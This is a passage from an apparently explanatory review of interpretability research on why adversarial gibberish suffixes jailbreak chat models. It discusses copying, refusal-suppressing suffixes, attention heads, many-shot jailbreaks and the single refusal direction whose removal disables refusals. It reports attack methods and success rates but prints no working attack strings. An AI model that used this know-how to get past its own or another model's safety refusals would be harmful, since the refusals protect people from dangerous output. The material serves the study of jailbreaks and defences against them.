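Their test with random targets also suggests that GCG does not usually work by setting off induction. The induction circuit copies random tokens as readily as English, so if GCG relied on it, random targets should be about as easy to force as sentences. GCG succeeded on fewer than 3% of random targets, against 40% of Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B. This may be partly because the attack strings were too short. With 256 attack tokens, Geiping and colleagues could force a 15-digit number that the model had no reason to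 produce, and they suspect that the string must grow at least in proportion to the target. That would be true if the string had to carry the target, but also if each target token simply needed a certain amount of influence from the string, without being copied from it.

Cherepanova and Zou compared how probable each target text was after the gibberish prompt and after a plain instruction to repeat the target, which was written out in full. For harmful texts on Llama-2-7B, a typical target token had a probability of about 62% after the gibberish and 8% after the instruction. On Vicuna-7B, the instruction did better for all three kinds of harmless text, with 91% against 77% for Wikipedia sentences. So at least on Llama-2, the gibberish achieved something that an open request to copy did not. The gap on harmless text may arise simply because a chat model that introduces the sentence before repeating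 it would give the sentence's first token a low probability.

The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the working prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. Punctuation rarely needs to be copied, so a list of useful words is evidently not enough. However, the test was strict, because a single wrong word in the output counted as a failure.

The gibberish is the user's entire message in these prompts. It contains no harmful request, so there may be nothing for the model to refuse. That would explain why harmful sentences were no harder to elicit than harmless ones, and on Llama-2-7B were the easiest of the four kinds, at 55%. The results are therefore better evidence about how gibberish produces a particular text than about how a suffix gets past a refusal.

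### One suffix, many requests

For suffixes attached to real harmful requests, the main argument against copying is that some of them work on many different requests. GCG's target sentence usually restates the request. If a suffix only made the model produce that sentence, then attaching it to a different request should make the model agree to the original request instead of the new one.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, tested this with 50 harmful requests. They ran GCG separately on each, which gave 50 suffixes of 20 tokens, and then tried every suffix on every request. Let $J(q_i, x_j)$ be 1 if the model gives a harmful response to request $q_i$ with the suffix $x_j$ that GCG found for request $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $N = 50$, the usual success rate and the rate for the best single suffix are

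$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J(q_i, x_i), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J(q_i, x_j).$$

On Llama-2, the first was 34% and the second was 88%. On the more resistant Llama-3, they were 2% and 18%. The 88% is the published figure for the best Llama-2 suffix. An earlier version of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gives 92%, which still circulates.

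A suffix picked at random did better across all the requests than suffixes did on the requests used to find them. The best suffix often failed on the request that GCG had used to find it. If suffixes worked by forcing a fixed sentence, that request should have been the easiest. Huang and colleagues attribute this result partly to luck in the search, since repeated runs on one request gave suffixes of very different strength, and partly to the choice of request. They also suspect that the standard target is a poor guide for the search. They propose that the strong suffixes, fewer than a tenth of the total, switch off refusal directly.

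Selection inflates the 88% somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose the best of 50 suffixes using the same requests on which they scored it. When they repeated the exercise with new requests, the best suffixes still generalized well. The judge is a more difficult problem. Llama Guard 2 labels a response safe or unsafe, so it could count an unsafe response about the wrong subject as a success. Huang and colleagues read some of the responses themselves, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

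More recent results don't depend on which explanation is right. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimized one suffix per model on 22 requests from different categories of harm, then tested it on 22 new ones. The suffix produced harmful answers to 32% of the new requests on Gemma-2-2B, 36% on Llama-3.2-3B and 59% on Qwen3-1.7B. It removed stock refusal phrases from all of the Qwen model's answers, but about two-fifths of those answers still weren't harmful. The differences between models mean little because each request accounts for 4.5 percentage points.

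Generalization rules out a fixed sentence but not copying, because induction copies whatever the prompt contains. A suffix could make a generic agreement likely and then trigger copying of the request, which would work on any request because the request is always in the prompt. Huang and colleagues have no experiment that excludes this.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes also strengthen prefilled answers, which is harder to reconcile with copying because the prefill already supplies the opening that the model would otherwise copy. Ball and colleagues linked a suffix's transfer to its push away from the refusal direction, which also fits a loss of refusal better than copying. They also found that, on some models, how closely a request's internal representation aligned with the refusal direction strongly predicted whether a transferred suffix would work on it, which a pure copying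 mechanism gives no reason to expect.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

Even if a suffix copies nothing, it might work by strengthening the model's general tendency to continue a text. The most detailed study of that tendency is *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a handwritten phrase that invites the model to continue. The model usually refuses when the phrase follows a harmful request inside the user's message, but it gives harmful answers much more often when the same phrase comes just after the marker that ends the message. Since the wording is identical, the difference must come from the phrase's position.

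Deng and colleagues used path patching to look for the attention heads behind this difference in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They patched one head's output at a time from the jailbroken run into the refusing run and measured the change in next-token probabilities. Over 100 samples, most heads had little effect, and the ones that mattered were concentrated in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The scoring formula, as printed, suits patching in the opposite direction, from the refusing run into the jailbroken one, so the later ablations are better evidence than the ranking of heads.

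In those ablations, they zeroed the output of each of the top ten heads with the jailbreak prompt in place. If harmful answers became more common, they called the head a safety head, because it had been helping the model resist the jailbreak. If harmful answers became less common, they called it a continuation head. The labels therefore describe each head's effect on this particular jailbreak.

They then did the reverse and multiplied the heads' outputs by five. The table gives attack success rates under the jailbreak prompt on three sets of harmful requests.

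| Requests | No change | Three continuation heads amplified | Three safety heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 64.2% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 63.0% | 16.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 92.0% | 16.0% |

Most of the increase came from the first continuation head, which alone raised the AdvBench rate from 16.0% to 53.9%. The fact that a few heads can tip the model either way is good causal evidence that some heads favour continuing and others favour stopping. But the experiment does not measure their normal influence, because a fivefold signal may be far outside the range later layers usually receive. The model also generated only 32 tokens per answer, so the judge scored little more than the opening.

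Deng and colleagues found that safety heads had different functions in the two models they studied. To separate recognizing harm from refusing, they asked each model to answer harmful requests with a word of acceptance and harmless ones with a word of refusal. Silencing the safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut its detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so those heads help it detect harm. Silencing them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold cut the model's score from 97.1% to 44.6%. The amplified model seems to have refused automatically, even when the task called for acceptance, so Qwen's safety heads probably drive the refusal itself.

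Deng and colleagues group adversarial suffixes with attacks that exploit continuation in their introduction, but they leave testing suffixes for later work. The phrase they tested was handwritten, and it worked because it stood outside the user's message. A GCG suffix stays inside the message, where this phrase mostly failed, so their result does not show what GCG strings do.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

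Researchers have better evidence of pattern-following in many-shot jailbreaking, where made-up exchanges with a compliant assistant come before the real question. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain the attack as ordinary learning from examples. Given enough examples, the model follows the compliant assistant's pattern instead of its safety training.

The strength of the attack grows smoothly with the number of examples. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that it follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. If $L(n)$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer after $n$ examples, then roughly

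$$L(n) \approx C\, n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log L(n) \approx \log C - \alpha \log n.$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The constant $C$ sets its height and $\alpha$ sets its steepness, and each doubling of the number of examples shrinks $L$ by the same factor. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same relationship on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including for examples in which the assistant only insults the user. The attack therefore depends only on the examples showing a consistent way of behaving, not on any harmful knowledge in them.

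How much harmful examples help an attack depends on who appears to be speaking in them. Additional harmful question-and-answer pairs helped less when made-up labels replaced the model's real role markers. A circuit that only matched repeated text should work about equally well with any consistent labels. The model seems to give more weight to examples that look like its own earlier turns.

It is less clear what the examples change inside the model. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal state at the last token of a fixed harmful question as they added examples before it. In two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the state moved steadily away from the region typical of harmful prompts and was on the harmless side after 16 examples.

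Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading $N$ harmful examples changes the model's internal state much as $N$ small training steps on those examples would. Their derivation starts with a model that has taken such a step and shows that its internal state shifts along the corresponding gradient. This result is correct for training, but the derivation assumes that reading has the same effect, a claim taken from earlier theory about learning from examples. The drift is a solid observation, and temporary fine-tuning is a reasonable hypothesis about its cause.

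*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) disputes that the examples are the main reason these attacks succeed. Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so the study varied the number of examples while keeping the length fixed. Success depended mainly on length and rose sharply near $2^{17}$ tokens, about 131,000. Using more examples changed only the point at which the model's resistance began to fail. On this view, safety training is less effective in very long contexts, regardless of their content.

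Both effects could be real, at different scales. Ackerman and Panickssery used at most 48 examples in a window of about 8,000 tokens, and the drift that Chen and colleagues measured was complete after 16 examples, so a breakdown at 131,000 tokens can't explain either result. Both effects may well help attacks that use thousands of examples.

None of this easily applies to a 20-token suffix, which contains no examples and is far too short to strain the context window. If such a suffix changes the model's internal state in a similar way, it must do so through a different mechanism.

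### The missing ablation

The direct test of the copying explanation would be to disable induction heads while an optimized suffix is in the prompt and see whether the model still complies. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, traces the information that flows out of the suffix but does not test induction heads.

The experiment is feasible because the repeated-random-sequence test finds induction heads in any open model. If an attack still worked after the ablation, that would be strong evidence against token-by-token copying, though heads that copy by meaning could still be involved. A failed attack would be harder to interpret, because chat models probably use induction heads to carry names and phrases from a question into an answer. An ablated model might therefore stop refusing but still produce nothing useful. Testing the ablated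 model on harmless requests as well would show how much of the failure was due to this damage.

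## Whether gibberish strings carry a hidden message

The persuasion explanation depends on language models being able to read text that people can't, as GPT-4 did with Base64. A model might pick up a role, a command or a tone from a few broken words, then comply for the same reasons it complies with a well-written jailbreak.

A gibberish string can carry a specific meaning if the search is designed to find one that does. Geiping and colleagues searched for a string that would have the same effect in a prompt as the name "Sam Altman" without using the name's tokens. When a user asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a joke about the resulting string, the model told one about Altman and OpenAI. The string starts with something close to "Sam", so it isn't pure noise. The usual GCG loss is designed to elicit a compliant opening rather than to encode a meaning, so this result doesn't show whether ordinary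 suffixes carry messages.

### Strategies that readers see in the strings

Geiping and colleagues read through the strings from their GCG searches and described several strategies that the strings seem to use.

Many strings imitate code, for instance with commands that would define a macro or rewrite a web address in a real program. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model treats code as a domain with its own rules, where what it learned about polite conversation doesn't apply, so it outputs whatever the fake program would output. They consider this the broadest mechanism in their collection.

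Other strings seem to make the model confuse the user's turn with its own. Some contain fragments that resemble the template markers between the two turns, and others open brackets or quotation marks without closing them. The model's answer then starts with the unwanted text, closes the brackets, and often returns to normal behaviour, as if the user had written the first part. This is the most convincing of the strategies because the closing brackets appear in the model's output and can be seen without interpreting the string.

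The search also produces strings that mix languages, and the foreign words are mostly Chinese, German or Russian. Handwritten jailbreaks that switch language usually rely on languages with little training data, in which models have had little safety training. That explanation fits Chinese and German poorly, because both are well represented in training data.

Some strings contain calls to action, fragments that name the task and ask for it, such as "write repeatedly". The refund strings also mention imaginary people who ask or speak, as in "Caroline asks", and Geiping and colleagues interpret these as appeals to authority. That interpretation seems weak, because a first name without a title or rank carries little authority, and strings this long contain plenty of other stray words.

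Geiping and colleagues searched for strings that would make Llama-2 refuse no matter what came before, and the results were fairly easy to read. The shorter ones named a dangerous subject and asked for a tutorial. So GCG can find a plain message when one works. The strings became harder to interpret as they got longer, as in the other attacks.

The system-prompt experiments give the best sense of how much these strategies matter. Strings with no letters, which can't contain a command, a name or a foreign word, recovered more of the hidden prompt than a string that looks a lot like an instruction. That string, found when the search could use only Chinese characters, included the words for "original text" and "previous message" and recovered 63% of the prompt on average.

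Geiping and colleagues warn that none of these strategies appears to be necessary. They cite a search that excluded brackets, dots and programming keywords, in which the attack was harder but still worked. That test also used the system-prompt task, so it doesn't directly show that jailbreaks can work without code.

### Asking the model to decode the string

People may be bad at reading these strings, but we can also ask the model to interpret them. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence that rewrites prompts before the model answers them. In these tests, Vicuna-13B often rewrote a GCG suffix as a sensible instruction. One suffix contained the words "laughed" and "mathematics" among other fragments, and Vicuna paraphrased it as a request for a humorous answer that used mathematical concepts. When Vicuna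 answered the original gibberish, it also promised mathematical equations, in a humorous way.

To test whether this was more than an anecdote, Ji and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same harmful request but different suffixes, and had Vicuna rewrite both. They showed people the two rewritten prompts and Vicuna's answer to one of the originals, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

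| How Vicuna rewrote the prompt | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | 62% |
| Summarized | 68% |
| Paraphrased | 74% |

If each question had two options and people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, a score of 74% means they could tell about 48% of the time. But the sample questions in the study's instructions have three or four options. If the real questions did too, guessing would give 33% or 25%, and the result would be stronger.

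The matches show that Vicuna often uses something from the suffix in both the paraphrase and the answer, but not that this is why it complied. A person can match a prompt with an answer from a single shared word, such as "mathematics", and the model could have picked up that word while other tokens prevented a refusal.

Ji and colleagues also sorted 100 of the paraphrases by the strategy they seemed to use.

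| What the paraphrase adds to the request | Cases |
|---|---|
| A particular output format | 25 |
| Code or a programming format | 23 |
| A change of tone | 17 |
| Role play | 10 |
| Another language | 8 |
| Nothing, because the suffix has disappeared | 17 |

They conclude that 83% of the decodings are meaningful and that this is close to the 74% from the matching test, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Random guessing would score 50% on the matching test, while the 83% has no such baseline because the researchers sorted the decodings themselves and didn't mix in paraphrases of random strings.

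Taken at face value, the categories also don't look much like persuasion. Almost none of the paraphrases would give the model a reason to comply. They are mostly instructions about style, such as requests for a poem, a test case or a cheerful tone. Even the role-play example only sets the text in a travel-related scenario, without giving the model a character to play.

If a gibberish string persuades the model through a hidden message, that message should survive a paraphrase at least some of the time. Ji and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna with 50 requests. GCG succeeded on all of them, but on only 20% after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts. Two kinds of readable jailbreak also succeeded on every request before paraphrasing, and on 36% and 50% afterward. Paraphrasing weakened all three attacks, perhaps because GPT-3.5 left out suspicious material, but it weakened GCG the most. In most cases,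 whatever made the GCG strings work was not in the meaning that GPT-3.5 extracted from them.

### Finding a meaning or inventing one

The strongest results for decoding gibberish strings come from *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to translate garbled prompts into readable English. The translations jailbroke several commercial models of the time more often than the originals did. If the translations are faithful, the garbled strings contained a message that other models could not interpret.

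A language model will produce a fluent paraphrase of almost anything, and can usually write a sentence around a list of random words, so a fluent paraphrase is weak evidence of a hidden message. Ji and colleagues found that their rewritten prompts were much more natural than the gibberish, but any competent rewriting would be. The matching test is better evidence because an invented meaning would match the answer only by chance or through words that both took from the string.

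Li and colleagues have a harder time ruling out that their translating model invented the message. They gave it information about what the string had achieved and invited it to use its imagination, so a capable model might write an effective jailbreak whatever string it received. They don't report a test with random strings, which would show how much of the success came from the translator.

The choice of string did matter, though. Among five strings found on the same model, the success rate of the translations ranged from 42.5% to 65.5%. With 200 requests per string, that gap is too wide to be sampling noise, so the translator was using something in the strings. But the model on which GCG found a string may have responded to something else. A string that happens to contain words for a tone or format gives a translator more material to use, even if those words did nothing in the original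 attack.

In one example from Li and colleagues, a suffix for Llama-2-13B-chat included a request to explain Scotland, and the model's harmful answers came with a promise to explain Scotland afterwards. That part of the string clearly affected the output. They suggest that the innocent topic may have distracted the model from the harmful request, but it's just as possible that the request about Scotland did nothing to make the model comply.

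Failed suffixes would make a good comparison, because a search produces thousands of them before it finds one that works, and they consist of similar tokens. If a decoder found equally sensible messages in the failures, the messages wouldn't explain why some suffixes work. Neither study reports this comparison.

### Which tokens matter

In pruning, researchers remove or replace a string's tokens and see what changes, which requires no decoder. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model with no safety training. They used a variant of GCG to find 2,473 ten-token prompts, none of them jailbreaks, that each made the model produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did.

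In 60% of the prompts, at least one token could be removed without changing the continuation, and these prompts lost 1.9 tokens on average. The removable tokens are probably filler, since the search has to put something in all ten positions. Digits, punctuation and scraps of code made up 33% of the removable tokens and 25% of the ones that had to stay. So some of the strange tokens are noise, but most of them affect the continuation.

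The last token matters most. Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never remove it without changing the continuation, and replacing it nearly always ruined the continuation. The last token also tends to lead naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. For example, one gibberish prompt ends in "regain", and its continuation starts with "power".

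The tokens before it act a bit like keywords. In one prompt, replacing "Dad" with "meal" changed a continuation about the need to protect "his family" into one about protecting "his food". In another, replacing "LOVE" with "radical" changed the word that the continuation quoted, which could be plain copying. But only about 3% of replacements changed just one word of the continuation. Within that group, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the original token.

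The order of the tokens matters, so the prompts are more than collections of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and measured how much the new continuation overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.02, or to 0.05 when they left the last token in place. They suspect that some neighbouring tokens belong together, such as two pieces of the same word.

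Ordinary text behaves much the same way. The Wikipedia passages could lose 57% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation, and their last token was also the most important. Some pruned passages read like telegrams but still produced the same continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts exploit the way language models process all text, which relies less on grammar than it appears to.

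This gives some support to a weak version of the persuasion explanation, in which the model picks up scattered meanings from a string that contains no coherent message. But it may not fully apply to jailbreaks. The last token of the tested prompts comes right before the continuation, so it has an obvious influence on the next word. In a chatbot, the assistant-start tokens come between the suffix and the answer, so the last token of the suffix doesn't have this advantage.

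### Rare words and unusual internal states

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied a wider range of models, including 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a tiny model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its optimized prompts would contain no word fragments. They searched for strings that could replace a natural prompt and leave the model's probabilities for the same continuations roughly unchanged.

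To measure the influence of a token, they removed it and checked how much less likely the prompt's usual continuations became. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are continuations that the model generates from the prompt $p$, and $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_k \mid p) - \log P(d_k \mid p_{-i})\Big].$$

One token in each prompt usually had far more influence than the rest. In models without instruction training, it was most often a punctuation mark, typically at or near the end, which fits what Rakotonirina and colleagues found about last tokens. Otherwise, nouns were the largest group. Natural prompts also depend on nouns and punctuation, so this pattern is not unique to optimized strings.

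In the two models whose training data Melamed and colleagues could check, optimized prompts used rarer tokens than natural prompts did. They suggest that the model has had less training on rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal to follow. Geiping and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama-2, where the same few "glitch tokens" kept appearing in their attack strings. These tokens, left over from web pages, have their own vocabulary entries but hardly appear in the training data. They therefore can't have much conventional meaning for the model, and their frequent use in attack strings counts against the idea that the strings are messages.

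Melamed and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to tell optimized prompts from natural ones. The probes used the state at the last token and were highly accurate, even when given only a few of its coordinates. The same kind of probe had close to chance accuracy at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so the strangeness of optimized prompts doesn't seem to be enough to explain why probes can detect them.

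Melamed and colleagues expected optimized prompts to work through something like a special mechanism. They tested this by setting the coordinates that best separated the two kinds of prompt to zero. This should have damaged optimized prompts more if they depended on those coordinates, but in most layers it damaged both kinds about equally. A probe can therefore detect a difference that the model may not use.

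They also projected the state at each layer onto the vocabulary to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the instruction-trained models, the predictions for an optimized prompt and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and became similar again in the last few. The model seems to reach the same output in a somewhat different way. If the string were a straightforward translation of the natural prompt, we would expect the predictions to be most alike in the middle layers, where models tend to represent meaning.

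None of these prompts had to overcome a refusal. The experiments show how a model processes gibberish that replaces ordinary text, but a jailbreak suffix may serve a different function.

### Suffixes as features

The decoded messages were mostly about style, which fits one version of the hidden-message idea. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that suffixes act as features. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where small changes that fool a classifier turned out to be patterns it uses to classify images, although people don't notice them. In a language model, a feature might be a tendency to answer in numbered points. A suffix that activates such a tendency strongly enough could override the tendency to refuse.

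If a strong but harmless feature can override refusal, it should be possible to find a working suffix without any harmful data. Zhao and colleagues collected harmless questions with harmless answers, rewrote all the answers in one style, and searched for a suffix that would produce that style on any question. They made one suffix for poems and one for numbered lists, then added each to 520 harmful requests.

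| Suffix from harmless data | Harmless requests answered in the style | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 87–88% | 67.8% | 88.3% |
| Poem | 77–88% | 0.0% | 66.8% |

The list result is striking because nothing in the search rewarded harmful answers or agreement to a harmful request. The poem suffix controlled Llama-2's style as reliably as the list suffix did, but the model still refused every harmful request. To make the model comply, a feature must therefore be strong and also conflict with refusing.

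Geiping and colleagues had seen something similar with a different loss, which penalized a fixed list of refusal phrases. Llama-2 often refused in Shakespearean English instead. A model can refuse more easily in verse than in a numbered list of steps, which may explain why the two suffixes differ, though Zhao and colleagues don't test this. The difference also appears without suffixes. When they fine-tuned models on the same harmless data, the lists weakened refusal far more than the poems did.

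They also measured how strongly a suffix dominates the model's final internal state before it starts its answer. They recorded this state for the request alone, the suffix alone, and both together, then correlated the combined state with each of the other two. When the suffix was a string of exclamation marks, the correlation was 0.99 with the request and 0.01 with the suffix. For GCG suffixes, the figures were 0.57 and 0.73. So a working suffix largely determines the state from which the model starts its answer. This is partly to be expected, because the state is used to predict the first word, and it must differ between a model about to comply and one about to refuse.

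Suffixes that come from harmful data are a more direct test of what jailbreak strings contain. Zhao and colleagues made several, added them to harmless questions, and looked for anything the answers had in common. With one suffix, answers tended to resemble programs in BASIC, an old programming language. With another, they were repetitive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other suffixes had no visible effect on style, but note that a feature could be present without people recognizing it. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

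One of their own results suggests that the visible style is sometimes a side effect. A suffix they describe as story-telling led Llama-2 to tell stories in response to only about a quarter of harmless questions, but it produced harmful answers to 93.5% of harmful requests. If the stories made the model comply, the two rates should be closer. This suffix, like the BASIC and repetition ones, was a set of vectors that don't correspond to real tokens, so it was less constrained than a GCG string. For a suffix made of real tokens, which produced bullet points, both rates were about 78%.

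A feature, such as a list format, is a middle case between a message and no message. A list-style suffix conveys something a person could have written in plain words, but it doesn't need to change what the model infers about the user or the request. It only has to make the model start its answer in a form that refusals rarely take.

### Persuading the character or disturbing its author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, reject the idea that gibberish strings work by persuasion. They start from the view that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people talking to a chatbot are talking to something like a character in a story that the model writes. Most jailbreaks written by people fit this view because they give the character a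 reason to behave differently.

Gibberish strings are hard to explain on this view. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model would expect the Assistant to become more obliging because a request ends in scrambled punctuation. They propose that the attack acts on the model rather than the character, exploiting faults that corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk could change a character's behaviour. In their view, the string makes the model produce a compliant opening by mistake. The model then continues as it normally would, because a character who has started to comply will probably go on.

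Marks and colleagues present this explanation as likely, not established, and it has two weaknesses. First, it gives the suffix no role once the answer's opening is in place, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes also make attacks succeed more often when that opening is prefilled. Second, it is hard to disprove. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning for arithmetic slips and miscounted letters, which they attribute to the limits of the model producing the character. If every behaviour that doesn't suit the character counts as a fault in the model, no string could show that the theory is wrong.

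Under the persuasion explanation, the author in the drunk author story might instead be sober and have read something in the string that people can't see, for instance that the Assistant character likes to please. The decoding experiments give this some support, though the messages they recovered are about format and tone, not the Assistant's character.

Another reply is that the strings do exploit a fault, which might come from how models represent concepts. Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their internal state, and they have far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Overlap between two concepts does little harm during training if they never occur together. But a search that can combine any tokens may bring such concepts together, so that their overlaps add up.

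Suppose that the internal state is a sum of concept directions $v_i$, each of length 1 and present with strength $a_i$. If a later layer checks for one concept $r$, such as refusal, by projecting the state onto $v_r$, it gets

$$h \cdot v_r = a_r + \sum_{i \neq r} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_r).$$

The sum on the right is interference from everything else in the prompt, and it stays small in ordinary text. But twenty unrelated concepts of strength 1, each with an overlap of −0.05, would completely cancel a refusal signal of strength 1. Each concept could be meaningful, and a decoder might even identify some of them, without their combination containing any message about whether to comply.

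The idea that optimized suffixes carry a hidden message is still a conjecture. The search tends to pick rare words, which fits the conjecture because rare words are more likely to combine concepts that seldom appeared together in training. The conjecture also predicts that a working suffix will reduce the signal along the direction the model uses for refusal, which researchers can measure without interpreting the string.

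## The refusal direction and how a suffix suppresses it

The refusal signal that a gibberish string cancels is easy to find. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified one direction in the residual stream of each chat model they studied that largely controlled whether the model refused.

### Finding, removing and adding the direction

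Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, and recorded its internal vectors at the assistant-start tokens. For each layer $\ell$ and each of those token positions $i$, they subtracted the average harmless vector from the average harmful one:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} X_i^{(\ell)} \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} X_i^{(\ell)}.$$

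Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as topic and wording, and leaves mostly what separates harmful requests as a group from harmless ones. The calculation gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on other requests and kept the one that best turned refusal off and on without otherwise changing the model's behaviour.

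To turn refusal off, they removed the direction from the model's internal state $h$. To turn it on, they added the direction. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the two operations are

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + r.$$

Real states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average harmless state is $(2, 1)$ and the average harmful state is $(5, 5)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The strength of the refusal signal in a state is the state's component along $\hat r$, which is 2 for the average harmless state and 7 for the average harmful one.

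| State | Coordinates | Component along the direction | Component perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | (6, 4) | 6.8 | −2.4 |
| The same, direction removed | (1.92, −1.44) | 0 | −2.4 |
| A harmless request | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| The same, direction added | (4, 6) | 7.2 | 0.4 |

Neither operation changes the perpendicular component, which is why a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position so that no later layer could restore it, but they added it only at the layer it came from.

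### The result on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models therefore seem to need the direction to refuse, and adding it is enough to make them refuse.

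The removal did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

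Llama 2 was a partial exception. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the 7B model gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of requests after the removal, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made much less difference for Qwen models, whose prompt is minimal. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference, so Llama 2 may respond differently to system prompts in general. Llama 2 must also have had some way to refuse that didn't depend on the direction.

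### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study an optimized suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models. They picked the suffix from 100 candidates because it worked on many requests. Then they took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes serve as a control, because any string of odd tokens between the request and the answer might disturb the model.

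At the last token before the answer, the cosine similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction was high for the harmful requests alone. It stayed high with random suffixes, so odd tokens alone are not enough to suppress it. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests.

Cosine similarity is the component along the direction divided by the length of the whole vector, so it could also fall if a suffix left the refusal component alone and added large components in other directions. To see where the change came from, Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head writes along the refusal direction and selected the eight that write the most on harmful requests. With the optimized suffix, these heads wrote much less along the direction, so the suffix removed much of what produces the refusal component.

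The same eight heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the optimized suffix was present, much of their attention moved from the request to the suffix. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any increase in attention to the suffix reduces attention to other positions. As a result, the heads probably pick up less from the request and carry less of the refusal signal to the tokens where the answer begins.

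This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. A suffix chosen because it works on many requests may also be atypical. The researchers also observed the shift in attention without reversing it, so they didn't show that the model would refuse again if the heads attended to the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues have since studied attention in a much larger set of suffixes.

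Later work has sometimes treated the question as settled. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal signals under several readable jailbreaks but left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed it. That analysis covered only one suffix, so it is limited evidence. Ball and colleagues provide better support. Across four models, they found a link between how far a suffix pushes the model away from refusal and how well it works on new requests.

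### Recognizing harm and refusing

A 2023 study led by GCG's first author found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed the model's internal representation of harmfulness. This seems to contradict the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, in which the suffix sharply reduced the refusal signal, and they point out the contrast themselves.

The findings conflict only if the model represents harmfulness and refusal as the same thing. The averages can't show whether it does, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. A difference between the two groups could reflect the content of the requests, the model's decision, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

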